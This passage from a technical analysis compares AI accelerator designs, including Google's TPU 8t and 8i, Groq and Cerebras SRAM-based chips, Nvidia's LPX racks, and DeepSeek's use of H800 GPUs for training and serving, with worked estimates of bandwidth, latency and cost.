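8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

Boardfly, the 8i's network, has three levels. Four chips sit on a board, copper cables connect every board to the seven others in its group, and optical links join 36 groups into a pod. The longest path between chips is 7 hops, presumably one between groups and up to three at each end. *Shiftfly* (2026), an outside analysis of TPU networks, also finds a maximum of 7 hops in a simulation. One drawback it shows is that each chip in Boardfly has seven links, while a 3D torus needs six.

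A pod of 36 groups has 1,152 chips, but Google counts only 1,024 as active. The other 128 are probably spares. If so, spares make up 11 percent of the pod, the same share as in Meta's arrangement, where 8 of every 72 GPUs are spares.

The distance between chips hardly matters when training chips average their gradients. Each chip can send a piece of its gradient to the next chip in a ring, and that chip adds its own values and passes the sum on. Every message goes only one hop, and all the links can be busy at once. A torus consists of such rings. Every TPU contains its own router, so the torus needs no separate switch chips, which helps Google extend it to 9,600 chips.

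In a mixture-of-experts model, a token's experts may be on any chip in the pod, so the token has to travel to them and the results have to return before the next layer can start. In a model with 60 such layers, each token would make 120 trips. At one microsecond per hop, the delay that Erdil assumes, 16-hop trips would add 1.9 ms per token, and 7-hop trips would add 0.8 ms. Most trips are shorter than the maximum, but each layer has to wait for its slowest message, and in a large batch some tokens will nearly always need a distant expert. Google estimates that Boardfly lowers delay by up to 50 percent in communication-heavy work.

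Training a mixture-of-experts model requires the same trips, and Gupta and Mugazambi recommend the torus specifically for "dense training". A message in the 1,024-chip torus travels 8 hops on average, taking up capacity on every link it crosses. But a training chip has thousands of tokens to work on at once, so it can do arithmetic on some while others are in transit. The delay barely slows training as long as the links have enough bandwidth, and Google doubled that bandwidth from Ironwood to the 8t. In decode, a chip has much less other work to do while it waits.

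### How deep the split goes

Google doesn't restrict either chip to one job. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both "support the full AI lifecycle", and Vahdat also says both can run various workloads. Judged by memory bandwidth, an 8t chip is about 25 percent slower at decoding than an 8i chip. Judged by peak speed, an 8i chip is 20 percent slower at arithmetic than an 8t chip. These estimates exclude any losses from a chip's SRAM and network, which could be much larger for a model that needs a full pod, since an 8i pod has only about a tenth as many active chips as an 8t pod.

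Google also assigns the 8i post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. Most people would call this part of training, so counting only 8t chips understates Google's training hardware. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The 8i is well suited to generating the rollouts, which is decode, but the parameter updates resemble pretraining and may run better on the 8t.

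Google made the split between training and serving chips even less clear in November 2026, when it added two more systems. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes them as new arrangements of the existing chips. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for work with very long contexts. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that this doubles the computing power, SRAM and HBM. The balance between arithmetic and memory therefore stays the same.

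The second system, TPU 8tx, uses the training chip for inference. It is designed for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data even while the chip processes them. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx combines the 8t's processor and memory with the 8i's Boardfly network and host computers based on AMD chips. Google claims that its latency is up to two times lower than the 8t's. The processor is the same, so most of that gain probably comes from the network. Google is offering the 8tx to companies and governments that want to adapt a model to private data and then run it without moving the data to another cluster.

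### Whether this was Google's first split

Tom's Hardware wrote in April that Google was "shipping two distinct chip designs for the first time" in the history of the TPU. The history doesn't support that:

- **TPU v1**, which Google revealed in 2016, could only do inference. The first TPU for training, v2, followed a year later.
- **TPU v4i** was an inference chip that Google deployed in 2020, as Patterson (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i*, recounts. Jouppi and colleagues date the v4 for training to 2021. They also list a "TPU v4 lite" for inference, which appears to be the same chip as the v4i.
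- **TPU v5e and v5p** were two designs in one generation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes v5e as optimized for cost and v5p for performance, and Google used v5p to train Gemini models. Their networks differed too, with a 2D torus of 256 chips for v5e and a 3D torus of 8,960 for v5p.
- **TPU v6**, also called Trillium, is missing from Jouppi and colleagues' history of training TPUs because, they write, it focused on inference.

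Google has separated training from inference, to varying degrees, for most of the TPU's existence. The two v5 chips differed mainly in price and size. The eighth generation appears to be the first in which Google announced a training chip and a serving chip together, and the 8i is the first of these chips to replace the torus with another kind of network.

### Amazon gave up separate chips, and Meta added one

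Amazon's cloud division, AWS, first built a chip for inference, Inferentia, and then one for training, Trainium. In a 2022 press release on Business Wire, an AWS vice president called Trainium "purpose built for high-performance training". An older AWS page describes software that let customers train a model on Trainium and deploy it on Inferentia.

This division didn't last, because AWS offered Trainium2 for both training and inference. When it introduced the chip, AWS reported that Trainium2 was already running a version of Llama 3.1 405B tuned for fast answers. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) noted that customers were using Trainium heavily for inference and that AWS had deployed more than a million of the chips. The second Inferentia dates from 2023. Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia*, a vendor's guide, found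 no announcement of a third and concluded that AWS preferred to improve one chip for both uses.

In December 2026 Amazon partly reversed course by announcing Trainium3SR, which combines Trainium3 with a new SRAM-based chip to speed up inference, according to Amazon's *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR，并公布Trainium、Graviton和Nitro系列新进展*. Trainium remains the general-purpose chip, and customers who need very fast answers get a second chip beside it. Unlike Google's split, this one adds a specialized chip to the general-purpose one instead of replacing it.

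The next general-purpose chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) gives Amazon's targets as ten times the computing power of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth. If Amazon meets them, Trainium4 will be able to do twice as many operations as Trainium3 for each byte it reads from memory. That would move it toward the 8t's end of the range, which might explain why Amazon wants separate hardware for decode.

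Training chips also differ in the kind of model they are built to train. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes the first chip in Meta's in-house MTIA family that Meta optimized for training. Meta built the chip to train recommendation models, not language models like the Muse models, which it trains on Nvidia GPUs at Prometheus. More than 99 percent of a recommendation model's parameters can be in its embedding tables, and training one depends more on communication between chips than on arithmetic.

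The MTIA 300 therefore has its network hardware inside the chip package, with a total bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s. It also has 16 "message engines" that carry out collectives. On a GPU, collectives share some processors with the model's arithmetic, so each slows the other down. Meta found that large matrix multiplications on the MTIA 300 lost less than 0.5 percent of their speed when collectives ran at the same time. Google's SparseCore, in a training chip, and CAE, in a serving chip, have a similar purpose. A chip's requirements depend on the kind of model as well as on whether the chip is used for training or serving.

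### Whether two designs pay

Google says that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. For inference, Google's Gupta and Mugazambi claim an improvement of "up to 80%" for the 8i, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly. Vahdat, also at Google, leaves out the "up to" and writes that businesses can serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost.

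They also don't isolate the effect of specialization, because they compare the new chips with an older one. Some of the gain in training may come from lower precision. The 8t's peak in FP4 is 2.7 times Ironwood's peak in FP8, the same ratio as the claimed gain per dollar. Google also says that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod, but this compares 121 exaFLOP/s (121,000 petaFLOP/s) in FP4 with 42.5 in FP8. FP4 doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units, so in FP8 the pod would reach about 60 exaFLOP/s, or 1.4 times Ironwood's figure. The 8i's memory bandwidth is only 18 percent higher than Ironwood's, so if the claimed 80 percent gain is right, most of it must come from the SRAM, the network, the CAE, lower precision or the price.

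It would be better to compare the pair with a single eighth-generation chip for both jobs, but Google did not build one. Nvidia's Rubin R200 is an imperfect substitute. Tom's Hardware lists it at 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for training, with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. One R200 therefore has nearly three times the 8t's peak speed and more than two and a half times the 8i's bandwidth. Specialization hasn't given Google the faster chip for either job, so any advantage must be in cost, power or pod size.

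The economic case for two designs is that customers don't pay for parts they won't use. A training customer doesn't need 384 MB of SRAM, and most serving customers don't need a network for 9,600 chips. Designing a second chip is expensive, but a large maker can spread the cost over many chips. Suppose the second design costs an extra $500 million and saves $1,000 per chip. It pays for itself after 500,000 chips. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Meta alone could rent 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027, so Google's sales are probably large enough. But Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium chips while still selling one design for both jobs, which suggests that volume alone doesn't determine whether a company makes two designs.

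Google may also save money by having two suppliers. Broadcom reportedly designs the 8t and MediaTek the 8i. Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, estimates that this could lower the cost per chip by up to 30 percent compared with using Broadcom alone. This supports competition between suppliers more than specialization, although having two designs makes it easier to divide the work.

The main risk of making separate chips is building too many of one and too few of the other. Google has to choose a chip's features years before customers use it, and it has to order each type well before it knows how much training and serving those customers will want. A company with a single type of chip can also train at night on the machines that serve users during the day. Google can do this with the 8i, but less efficiently than with a chip designed for both.

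This risk is currently small because demand exceeds supply. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips*, reports that customers have reserved all existing TPUs. In the same article, Vahdat argues that purpose-built hardware brings greater benefits than one universal chip for the whole market. A shortage makes either type easier to sell, but manufacturing capacity used for one is not available for the other.

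Having two chips also adds software work. Jouppi and colleagues credit much of the TPU's success to a design that hardly changed over five generations, so engineers could reuse their work on each new chip. Google's compiler hides the differences between the 8t and 8i networks from most users, but engineers who want the best speed still have to tune their code separately for SparseCore and for the CAE. Google can spread that work across thousands of engineers and its own models, but a customer with a few hundred chips may prefer to learn only one chip.

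## Groq and Cerebras: chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Google's TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as the TPU 8t, but it still keeps a large model's parameters in HBM. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, keep the parameters in SRAM instead. Their chips can read memory far faster than any GPU, but each holds little data for its size. Groq's chip is the LPU (language processing unit). Nvidia licensed the design in December 2025 and now sells a version called the Groq 3 LPU, in racks called LPX. Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other makers cut into dozens of chips.

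The table compares the current Groq and Cerebras racks with Nvidia's newest GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia and Cerebras (2026) published the specifications. The last two rows assume that each rack holds one copy of the example model, which has 70 billion 8-bit parameters.

| | Groq 3 LPX | Cerebras CS-4 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per rack | 256 LPUs | 3 wafers | 72 GPUs |
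| Memory per chip | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 44 GB of SRAM | 288 GB of HBM |
| Bandwidth per chip | 150 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Memory per rack | 128 GB | 132 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Chips needed to hold 70 GB | 140 | 2 | 1 |
| Users with 32,000 tokens each who fit in the rack | 11 | 11 | about 3,900 |

### What SRAM does to speed and cost

During decode, an H100 takes 21 ms per token to read the example model from HBM. Cerebras (2024) used this limit to explain why Nvidia, AMD and Google chips served models at similar speeds despite their different designs. With 140 LPUs, each chip reads only its own half gigabyte of the model, which takes 3.3 microseconds. At that rate, memory would allow 300,000 tokens per second for one user. Real systems reach a few thousand because the chips also have to do arithmetic and exchange results.

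The extra bandwidth makes large batches less useful. Under Erdil's formula, an H100 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading the parameters when the batch reaches about 295 users. An LPU, which performs 1.2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, reaches that point at 4 users.

The KV caches also fill the available memory quickly. An LPX rack has 58 GB left after loading the model, enough for 11 users with 32,000 tokens each. If each user got the roughly 3,400 tokens per second that an LPX system has reached with a smaller model, the rack would produce about 38,000 tokens per second. A full NVL72 rack would serve 3,900 users, but it would have to read all its memory at every step, which takes 13 ms. Each user would get only 77 tokens per second, and the rack would produce about 300,000 tokens per second in total. The LPX rack would be about 45 times faster for each user but produce an eighth as much in total.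 Both estimates are optimistic, because the larger model would probably run more slowly on the LPX rack and the GPU estimate leaves out network delays.

*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at a context of 1 million tokens takes at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Twenty wafers hold 880 GB, so the estimate must assume about 4 bits per parameter. Xie and colleagues also estimate that getting started requires more than $20 million and 1 megawatt of power. If that is the price of 20 wafers, each costs about $1 million.

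At that price, a CS-4 rack serving the 70 GB model would cost $270,000 for each of its 11 users. Eight H100s would hold the same model and serve 108 users, at about $2,800 per user if the server costs $300,000. However, the H100s would give each user only about 42 tokens per second, while Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 on the largest models. If the CS-4 reached that speed for each of the 11 users here, a token would cost about the same on either system. The H100 dates from 2022, though, and newer GPUs would probably be cheaper per token.

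### How Groq plans every transfer in advance

In an ordinary network, a chip may have to request another chip's partial results and wait for confirmation, and a message may have to wait while another uses the same link. The messages in single-user decode are so small that these delays can take longer than sending the data.

Groq's compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, schedules data movement before the model runs. It uses the known speed of every arithmetic unit and link to plan on which clock cycle each piece of data leaves a chip, which of the chip's 96 links it takes and when it arrives. The receiving chip can use the data as soon as it arrives, without a request or confirmation. LPUs also pass data on for one another, so they don't need separate network switches within the rack.

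The compiler's plan works only if the hardware's timing matches it exactly. A GPU has caches, small memories that the hardware fills automatically, and it isn't always possible to predict whether a value will be there when a program needs it. The LPU has no caches, and the software places every value. The clocks of different chips also drift apart slightly, so the links correct for the drift and the software periodically resynchronizes the chips.

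LPUs send data in pieces of 320 bytes, so a list of 8,192 values at 8 bits each needs 26 pieces. According to Nvidia's description of the system, an LPU sends the first piece as soon as it has computed 320 values and continues the multiplication while that piece is on its way.

### How Cerebras uses a whole wafer

Cerebras avoids most communication between chips by making the chip bigger. Its wafer covers 46,225 square millimeters, about 58 times the area of a large GPU die. It contains 900,000 small cores, each with about 49 KB of SRAM. The cores exchange data over connections on the wafer itself, which carry a total of 53.5 petabytes per second.

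Connections to other wafers are far slower. One wafer can exchange 300 GB/s (2.4 terabits per second) with the outside, less than the 450 GB/s of a single H100's scale-up links. Cerebras therefore divides a model by layers. In the 80-layer example, one wafer could hold the first 40 layers and another the rest, so each token's list of values would cross between wafers only once. The crossing takes as little as 2 microseconds on a direct link.

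This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, lets the wafers work on different users' tokens at the same time, but it doesn't produce any single token faster. Splitting each layer over several wafers could do that if the links between wafers were fast enough. Xie and colleagues think the links are still too slow, even for spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer over several wafers.

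The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, uses the same wafer design as the CS-3 from 2024 at twice the clock speed. Bandwidth and arithmetic speed doubled, but memory stayed at 44 GB. Cerebras reports a sixfold increase because it compares a rack of three new wafers with one old wafer. It also claims up to 10 times more throughput per watt. Xie and colleagues estimate that a rack draws 125 to 135 kW, nearly twice as much per wafer as the CS-3, and expect "at best a slight improvement" in performance per watt. The tenfold figure can't come from the wafer alone. It may depend on a particular way of serving a model, such as giving part of the work to other chips.

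### What the LIMINAL study found

The limit study by Davies and colleagues at Nvidia helps to explain why such enormous bandwidth produces a much smaller gain in speed. Their mathematical model, LIMINAL, leaves out the internal design of a chip. It uses only arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and the delay when chips exchange results. The time for one decode step is:

T = max(T_compute, T_memory) + T_exposed

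T_compute is the time for the arithmetic, and T_memory is the time to read the parameters and KV caches. Chips can do both at once, so only the longer time counts. T_exposed is the time spent waiting for other chips. LIMINAL assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger ones. It also assumes that memory always delivers data on time and that software adds no delay, so its results are upper limits.

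One of the study's designs is an SRAM chip similar to the LPU, with 512 MB of memory and 117 TB/s of bandwidth. The baseline is a GPU-like chip with 4 TB/s of HBM bandwidth. The table shows the formula's results for the example model, with one user and a short context. The SRAM case uses 140 chips, slightly more than the 128 that Davies and colleagues allow for splitting one layer.

| | 1.5 microseconds per exchange | 0.2 microseconds per exchange |
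|---|---|---|
| 128 HBM chips | about 2,000 tokens per second | about 5,400 |
| 140 SRAM chips | about 2,700 tokens per second | about 19,000 |

With the longer delay, chips with 29 times the bandwidth are only about 36 percent faster, because they spend 99 percent of the time waiting for one another. With the shorter delay, they are 3.5 times as fast. Groq's planned transfers therefore matter as much as its SRAM. In the study's own results, doubling or quadrupling HBM bandwidth helps a great deal, but further increases help less and less.

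Memory capacity is the other limit. Serving Llama 3 405B to 32 users at 64,000 tokens each needs 881 GB of memory, which would take about 1,760 LPUs or 20 Cerebras wafers, but only four Rubin GPUs. Davies and colleagues found that SRAM and wafer designs were nearly 10 times less cost-effective than memory-based designs when users could accept slow answers. The SRAM and wafer designs did better at the highest speeds. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, a wafer design gave each user 1.6 times the speed of the baseline and at least 10 times as much output per watt at that speed. The real Cerebras wafer has four times the memory of the one in the study, so a real system should need fewer wafers than LIMINAL predicts.

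Davies and colleagues concluded that memory such as HBM or stacked DRAM was the most attractive choice overall, because one system could serve many kinds of models and users. They also thought that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. Judging by the table, the second conclusion depends heavily on the assumed delay. But no one has shown that 140 chips can complete every exchange in 0.2 microseconds.

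### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

Nvidia decided to sell both kinds of hardware. In December 2025 it took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired some of Groq's staff, including founder Jonathan Ross and president Sunny Madra. Groq said it would remain independent and keep its cloud service running. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into future products.

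Nvidia agreed to pay $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It valued the developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. Nvidia may have paid mostly for the team and for the time it saved by not developing such a chip itself.

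In March 2026 Nvidia presented the LPX rack as a companion to its Vera Rubin GPUs. The main arrangement, attention-FFN disaggregation, divides each layer of the model. FFN stands for feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes every token separately. A request goes through these steps:

1. The GPUs process the prompt (prefill) and store the KV cache in their HBM.
2. For each new token, the GPUs carry out the attention step of the first layer, which needs the cache, and send the resulting list of values to the LPUs.
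3. The LPUs run the feed-forward part, or the token's experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and send the result back.
4. The two kinds of chips repeat this for every layer, until the GPUs can select the next token.

jianyuh (2026), in *Nvidia Inference*, explains the division by what each part has to remember. Attention depends on a cache that grows with every token and differs for every user, so it needs large memory. The feed-forward part depends only on the token and on fixed parameters, which all users share. The LPUs therefore don't have to store any caches, which would otherwise fill their SRAM after a few users.

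In Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward matrices contain about 56 billion of the 70 billion parameters, so 113 LPUs could hold them in 8-bit form. Each token's activations would cross between GPUs and LPUs 160 times, twice in each of the 80 layers. With 16-bit values, each crossing would carry 16 KB, or 2.6 MB per token. The 5.2 GB key-value cache of a user with 32,000 tokens would stay in GPU memory.

The crossings limit the speed. At 400 tokens per second, each token has 2.5 ms to make all 160 crossings, or about 16 microseconds per crossing, including the arithmetic. According to jianyuh, the data travel over Ethernet, and the system keeps several groups of tokens in circulation so that neither kind of chip sits idle. A user still has to wait for every crossing.

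Nvidia offers two other arrangements. In one, the GPUs do only the prefill and send the KV cache to the LPX rack, which does all the decode. This suits smaller models, since the parameters and caches must fit in SRAM. In the other, called speculative decoding, the LPUs run a small model that predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model on the GPUs checks the predictions all at once. The racks exchange only the predicted tokens and the results of the check.

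### What Nvidia says the combination gains

Nvidia projects that the combined system can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older GB200 NVL72 rack. The comparison assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters, a context of 400,000 tokens and a speed of 400 tokens per second for each user.

This result depends heavily on the speed chosen. Xie and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for GB200-generation GPUs at about 200 tokens per second on the largest models, and the realistic speed at about 100. A system pushed beyond its practical speed can serve very few users, so almost any alternative looks far better. The 35-fold figure also includes the improvement from GB200 to Vera Rubin.

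Nvidia estimates that Vera Rubin alone could bring in up to 5 times as much revenue per megawatt as GB200, and Vera Rubin with LPX up to 10 times as much. Adding the LPUs would therefore about double the revenue. That estimate depends on customers paying $45 or $150 per million tokens for the two fastest tiers of service.

Such a service also needs a lot of hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 4,000 LPUs, or 16 racks, if nearly all its parameters were in the experts. Xie and colleagues point to another drawback, which also applies to Cerebras: buyers have to choose the mix of chips in advance, as Google does with its two TPUs, and the right mix can change during the five or more years the hardware is in use. For example, reasoning models increased decode's share of the work, and then AI agents reduced the computation needed for prefill by reusing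 stored prompts.

### Can these chips train a model?

Cerebras has shown that a chip with only SRAM can train models. In 2024 it described the wafer in its CS-3 as "purpose built for training" large models, and said in a statement on Business Wire that customers had used its systems to train open-source models with millions of downloads. ServeTheHome, covering a Cerebras talk that year, reported that the chip was training large models every day.

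The small SRAM is less of an obstacle in training than in serving. Training the example model takes 1.12 TB before activations, which would fill 26 wafers or 2,240 LPUs. But Cerebras can keep the parameters and the optimizer's values in separate memory of up to 1.2 petabytes and send the layers to the wafer one after another. A CS-3 can receive about 150 GB/s, so the 140 GB of 16-bit parameters take 0.9 seconds to arrive. Training spreads that time over a large batch of tokens, while in decode one user would wait 0.9 seconds for every token.

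Keeping the model in on-chip memory is uneconomical for training, because training reuses each parameter so often that it needs little memory bandwidth, and the SRAM takes up area that could hold more arithmetic units. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* lists 7,500 teraFLOP/s in FP16 for the previous wafer, in a system that draws up to 23 kW. That is about 0.33 teraFLOP/s per watt, compared with about 1.4 in BF16 for an H100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cerebras, because the 23 kW covers the whole system and the H100's 700 watts cover only the GPU.

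Advertised speeds don't reflect this difference. Tom's Hardware put one CS-3 at about 62 H100s in theory, but that ratio is based on peak speeds that assume sparsity. The same article reports Cerebras's claim that 2,048 systems could train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in one day. If the model is Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, each system would need to do about 4.7 petaFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Twelve H100s could do that at an MFU of 40 percent. They would draw about 8 kW, not counting their servers, compared with 23 kW for the CS-3.

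Cerebras has shifted its business toward inference. Its CS-4 announcement is about inference, although StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* describes the system as designed for training too. Nvidia sells LPX only for inference and leaves training to its GPUs. An LPU could perform the matrix multiplications of a backward pass, but a customer would need nine LPX racks to hold the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model, and would pay for bandwidth that the job hardly uses.

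### Measured speeds and deployed capacity

The best independent measurement of LPX so far comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services. In August 2026 it measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model, with a 100,000-token context, and 3,382 with a 10,000-token context. The test ran on a system in Nvidia's own data center, so it doesn't show how fast the service would be with many paying customers.

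Nvidia measured 4,767 tokens per second on coding questions with the same model. Ordinary decoding takes about as long per token for code as for other text, so the higher speed may come from speculative decoding, which works best when the next tokens are easy to guess. A different way of counting tokens could also explain part of the difference.

Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for the CS-4 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and says this is up to 30 times faster than GPUs. It bases its comparisons on both outside and internal tests. The result doesn't show that the CS-4 is faster than LPX, because GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion.

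In August 2026 OpenAI launched Ultrafast mode, which runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras chips. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that this makes the model about 14 times faster. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit the context there to 256,000 tokens instead of the full million, to save SRAM. Some experts were surprised that customers would pay extra for such speed. SemiAnalysis had long considered the wafer's weaknesses too serious, but by May 2026 it saw this demand as the main reason OpenAI was spending tens of billions of dollars on Cerebras computing.

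Most of Cerebras's data center capacity is probably still to come. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026) lists 600 megawatts of capacity and a $25.4 billion order backlog. That much power would be enough for about 4,600 CS-4 racks, with 14,000 wafers. But Cerebras expects core revenue of only $940 million to $960 million for 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), so the backlog equals about 27 years of sales at the current rate. Two thirds of its third-quarter revenue came from cloud and other services, and hardware sales fell. In November, Cerebras announced a deal with Microsoft that helped raise its share price by 17 percent, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

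LPX is at an earlier stage. Nvidia (2026) announced full production in August and named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. Groq, which had licensed its technology to Nvidia eight months earlier, also plans to install the racks. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* lists CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the first customers too, but Nvidia didn't name them in its announcement.

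## DeepSeek and Prime Intellect: training and serving on the same GPUs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and also used H800s to serve V3 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3. Training and serving differ in how many GPUs work together, how DeepSeek divides the model among them and what data they send each other. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, runs a large amount of inference as part of its training runs.

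### Training V3 on 2,048 H800s

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia changed to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the H800 has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which doesn't matter for language models, and its scale-up network carries 200 GB/s in each direction instead of the H100's 450. Each server has eight H800s, and each GPU has its own 50 GB/s connection to the scale-out network. In practice, the GPUs reach about 160 GB/s inside a server and 40 GB/s between servers.

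V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Most of its 61 layers have 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them plus one expert that all tokens share. If the eight were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slow scale-out network eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 experts on each of eight servers and limited every token to experts on four servers. A token with several experts on one server crosses the network to that server once, then reaches each expert over the faster links inside it.

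DeepSeek also avoided splitting a layer's matrices across GPUs during training, because that depends on a fast scale-up network. It sometimes does split them when serving, to shorten the time per token. Up to 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800 manage communication during training instead of doing arithmetic. In serving, the network cards move the data, which leaves the cores free.

### Separate groups for prefill and decode

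Like many operators, DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on different servers, which also keeps one user's long prompt from delaying everyone else's answers. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a competing system, DeepSeek's prefill groups each have 32 GPUs in four servers, and its decode groups each have 144 GPUs in 18 servers.

Both groups use expert parallelism, in which each GPU stores a few experts and receives the tokens routed to them. Each prefill GPU holds nine routed experts plus the shared one. Thirty-two GPUs therefore have room for 288 routed experts, so DeepSeek can store extra copies of busy ones. Each decode GPU holds only about two routed experts.

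Prefill works well in a small group of GPUs because a single prompt contains thousands of tokens, enough to keep all the experts busy. In decode, each user adds only one token per step. With 64 users, and each token going to 8 of the 256 experts, an expert receives two tokens on average. If the choices are random, about 87 percent of the experts receive at least one token, so the GPUs have to read most of the model to process 64 tokens. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that a similar DeepSeek model performs about 11 operations per byte in decode with 64 users, and about 1,000 in prefill. The H800 has the same memory bandwidth and 8-bit speed as the H100, so its threshold is also 591 operations per byte. The model is therefore memory-bound in decode and compute-bound in prefill.

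A group of 144 GPUs can combine requests from far more users. DeepSeek published figures for its service in 2025, and The Decoder reports that a server produced about 14,800 tokens per second in decode while each user received 20 to 22. This is 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, which implies about 88 users per GPU and 12,700 in the group. An average expert would receive about 400 tokens per step. DeepSeek splits the batch in two so that the GPUs can compute on one half while the other half's tokens are in transit. Each half gives an expert about 200 tokens, not far below the H100's break-even batch of 295. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that each server produces more when more servers share the experts.

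Serving this many users at once would normally fill the memory with KV caches. V3 compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one shorter list, which takes 70 KB per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model with fewer parameters, needs 516 KB. The smaller cache also means that running prefill and decode on separate GPUs adds little delay. A prompt of 2,000 tokens produces a 140 MB cache, which one 50 GB/s link can carry from a prefill GPU to a decode GPU in about 3 ms. The cache for 32,000 tokens takes 45 ms, about as long as a user of DeepSeek's service waits for one token.

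### The network's limit on speed

Expert parallelism helps with memory but adds traffic. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast V3 could generate text if the network were the only limit. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens in each half of the batch. Every token is a list of about 7,000 values, which travels to nine experts at one byte per value and comes back at two bytes:

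3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

With two halves and 61 layers, a step takes 14.8 ms, so each user can get 67 tokens per second. On a GB200 NVL72 rack, with 900 GB/s between GPUs, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Nobody had tested that figure, and it assumes that arithmetic takes no longer than communication.

DeepSeek's users received about a third of the limit of 67 tokens per second. This is partly because the batch was larger. Serving 88 users per GPU instead of 64 would lower the limit to 49. Zhao and colleagues add that attention often takes longer than communication when contexts are long. V3 can partly offset this with its own form of speculative decoding, which guesses one token ahead. The guess is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, and users get their text 1.8 times faster.

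### Serving by day, research by night

DeepSeek's figures cover 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives a peak of 278 servers (2,224 GPUs) and an average of 226.75 (1,814 GPUs). At its peak, the service used slightly more GPUs than DeepSeek had used to train V3. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training.

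If 278 servers were available all day, about 51 of them were free on average. That is 410 GPUs, or 9,840 GPU-hours per day. Pandaily puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, enough for 2.79 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The free servers would need more than nine months to supply that many, while the service used the same amount every 64 days. The free servers are also poorly suited to one long synchronous run, because their number changes by the hour and DeepSeek needs them back when users return. They would work better for small experiments or for generating rollouts.

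Processing a token costs less in prefill than in decode on the same GPU. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, gives DeepSeek's estimated cost as $87,072 per day, based on a rental price of $2 per hour for each H800. At that price, an eight-GPU server costs $16 per hour. In an hour, it can produce 53 million tokens in decode, at $0.30 per million, or process 265 million in prefill (73,700 per second), at $0.06 per million.

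DeepSeek probably had far more GPUs than either its training run or its service used. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, not all in the same place. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also used them for trading. If the estimate is right, V3's training cluster contained about a tenth of the total, so a company's total GPU count can be much larger than the number used in its largest training run.

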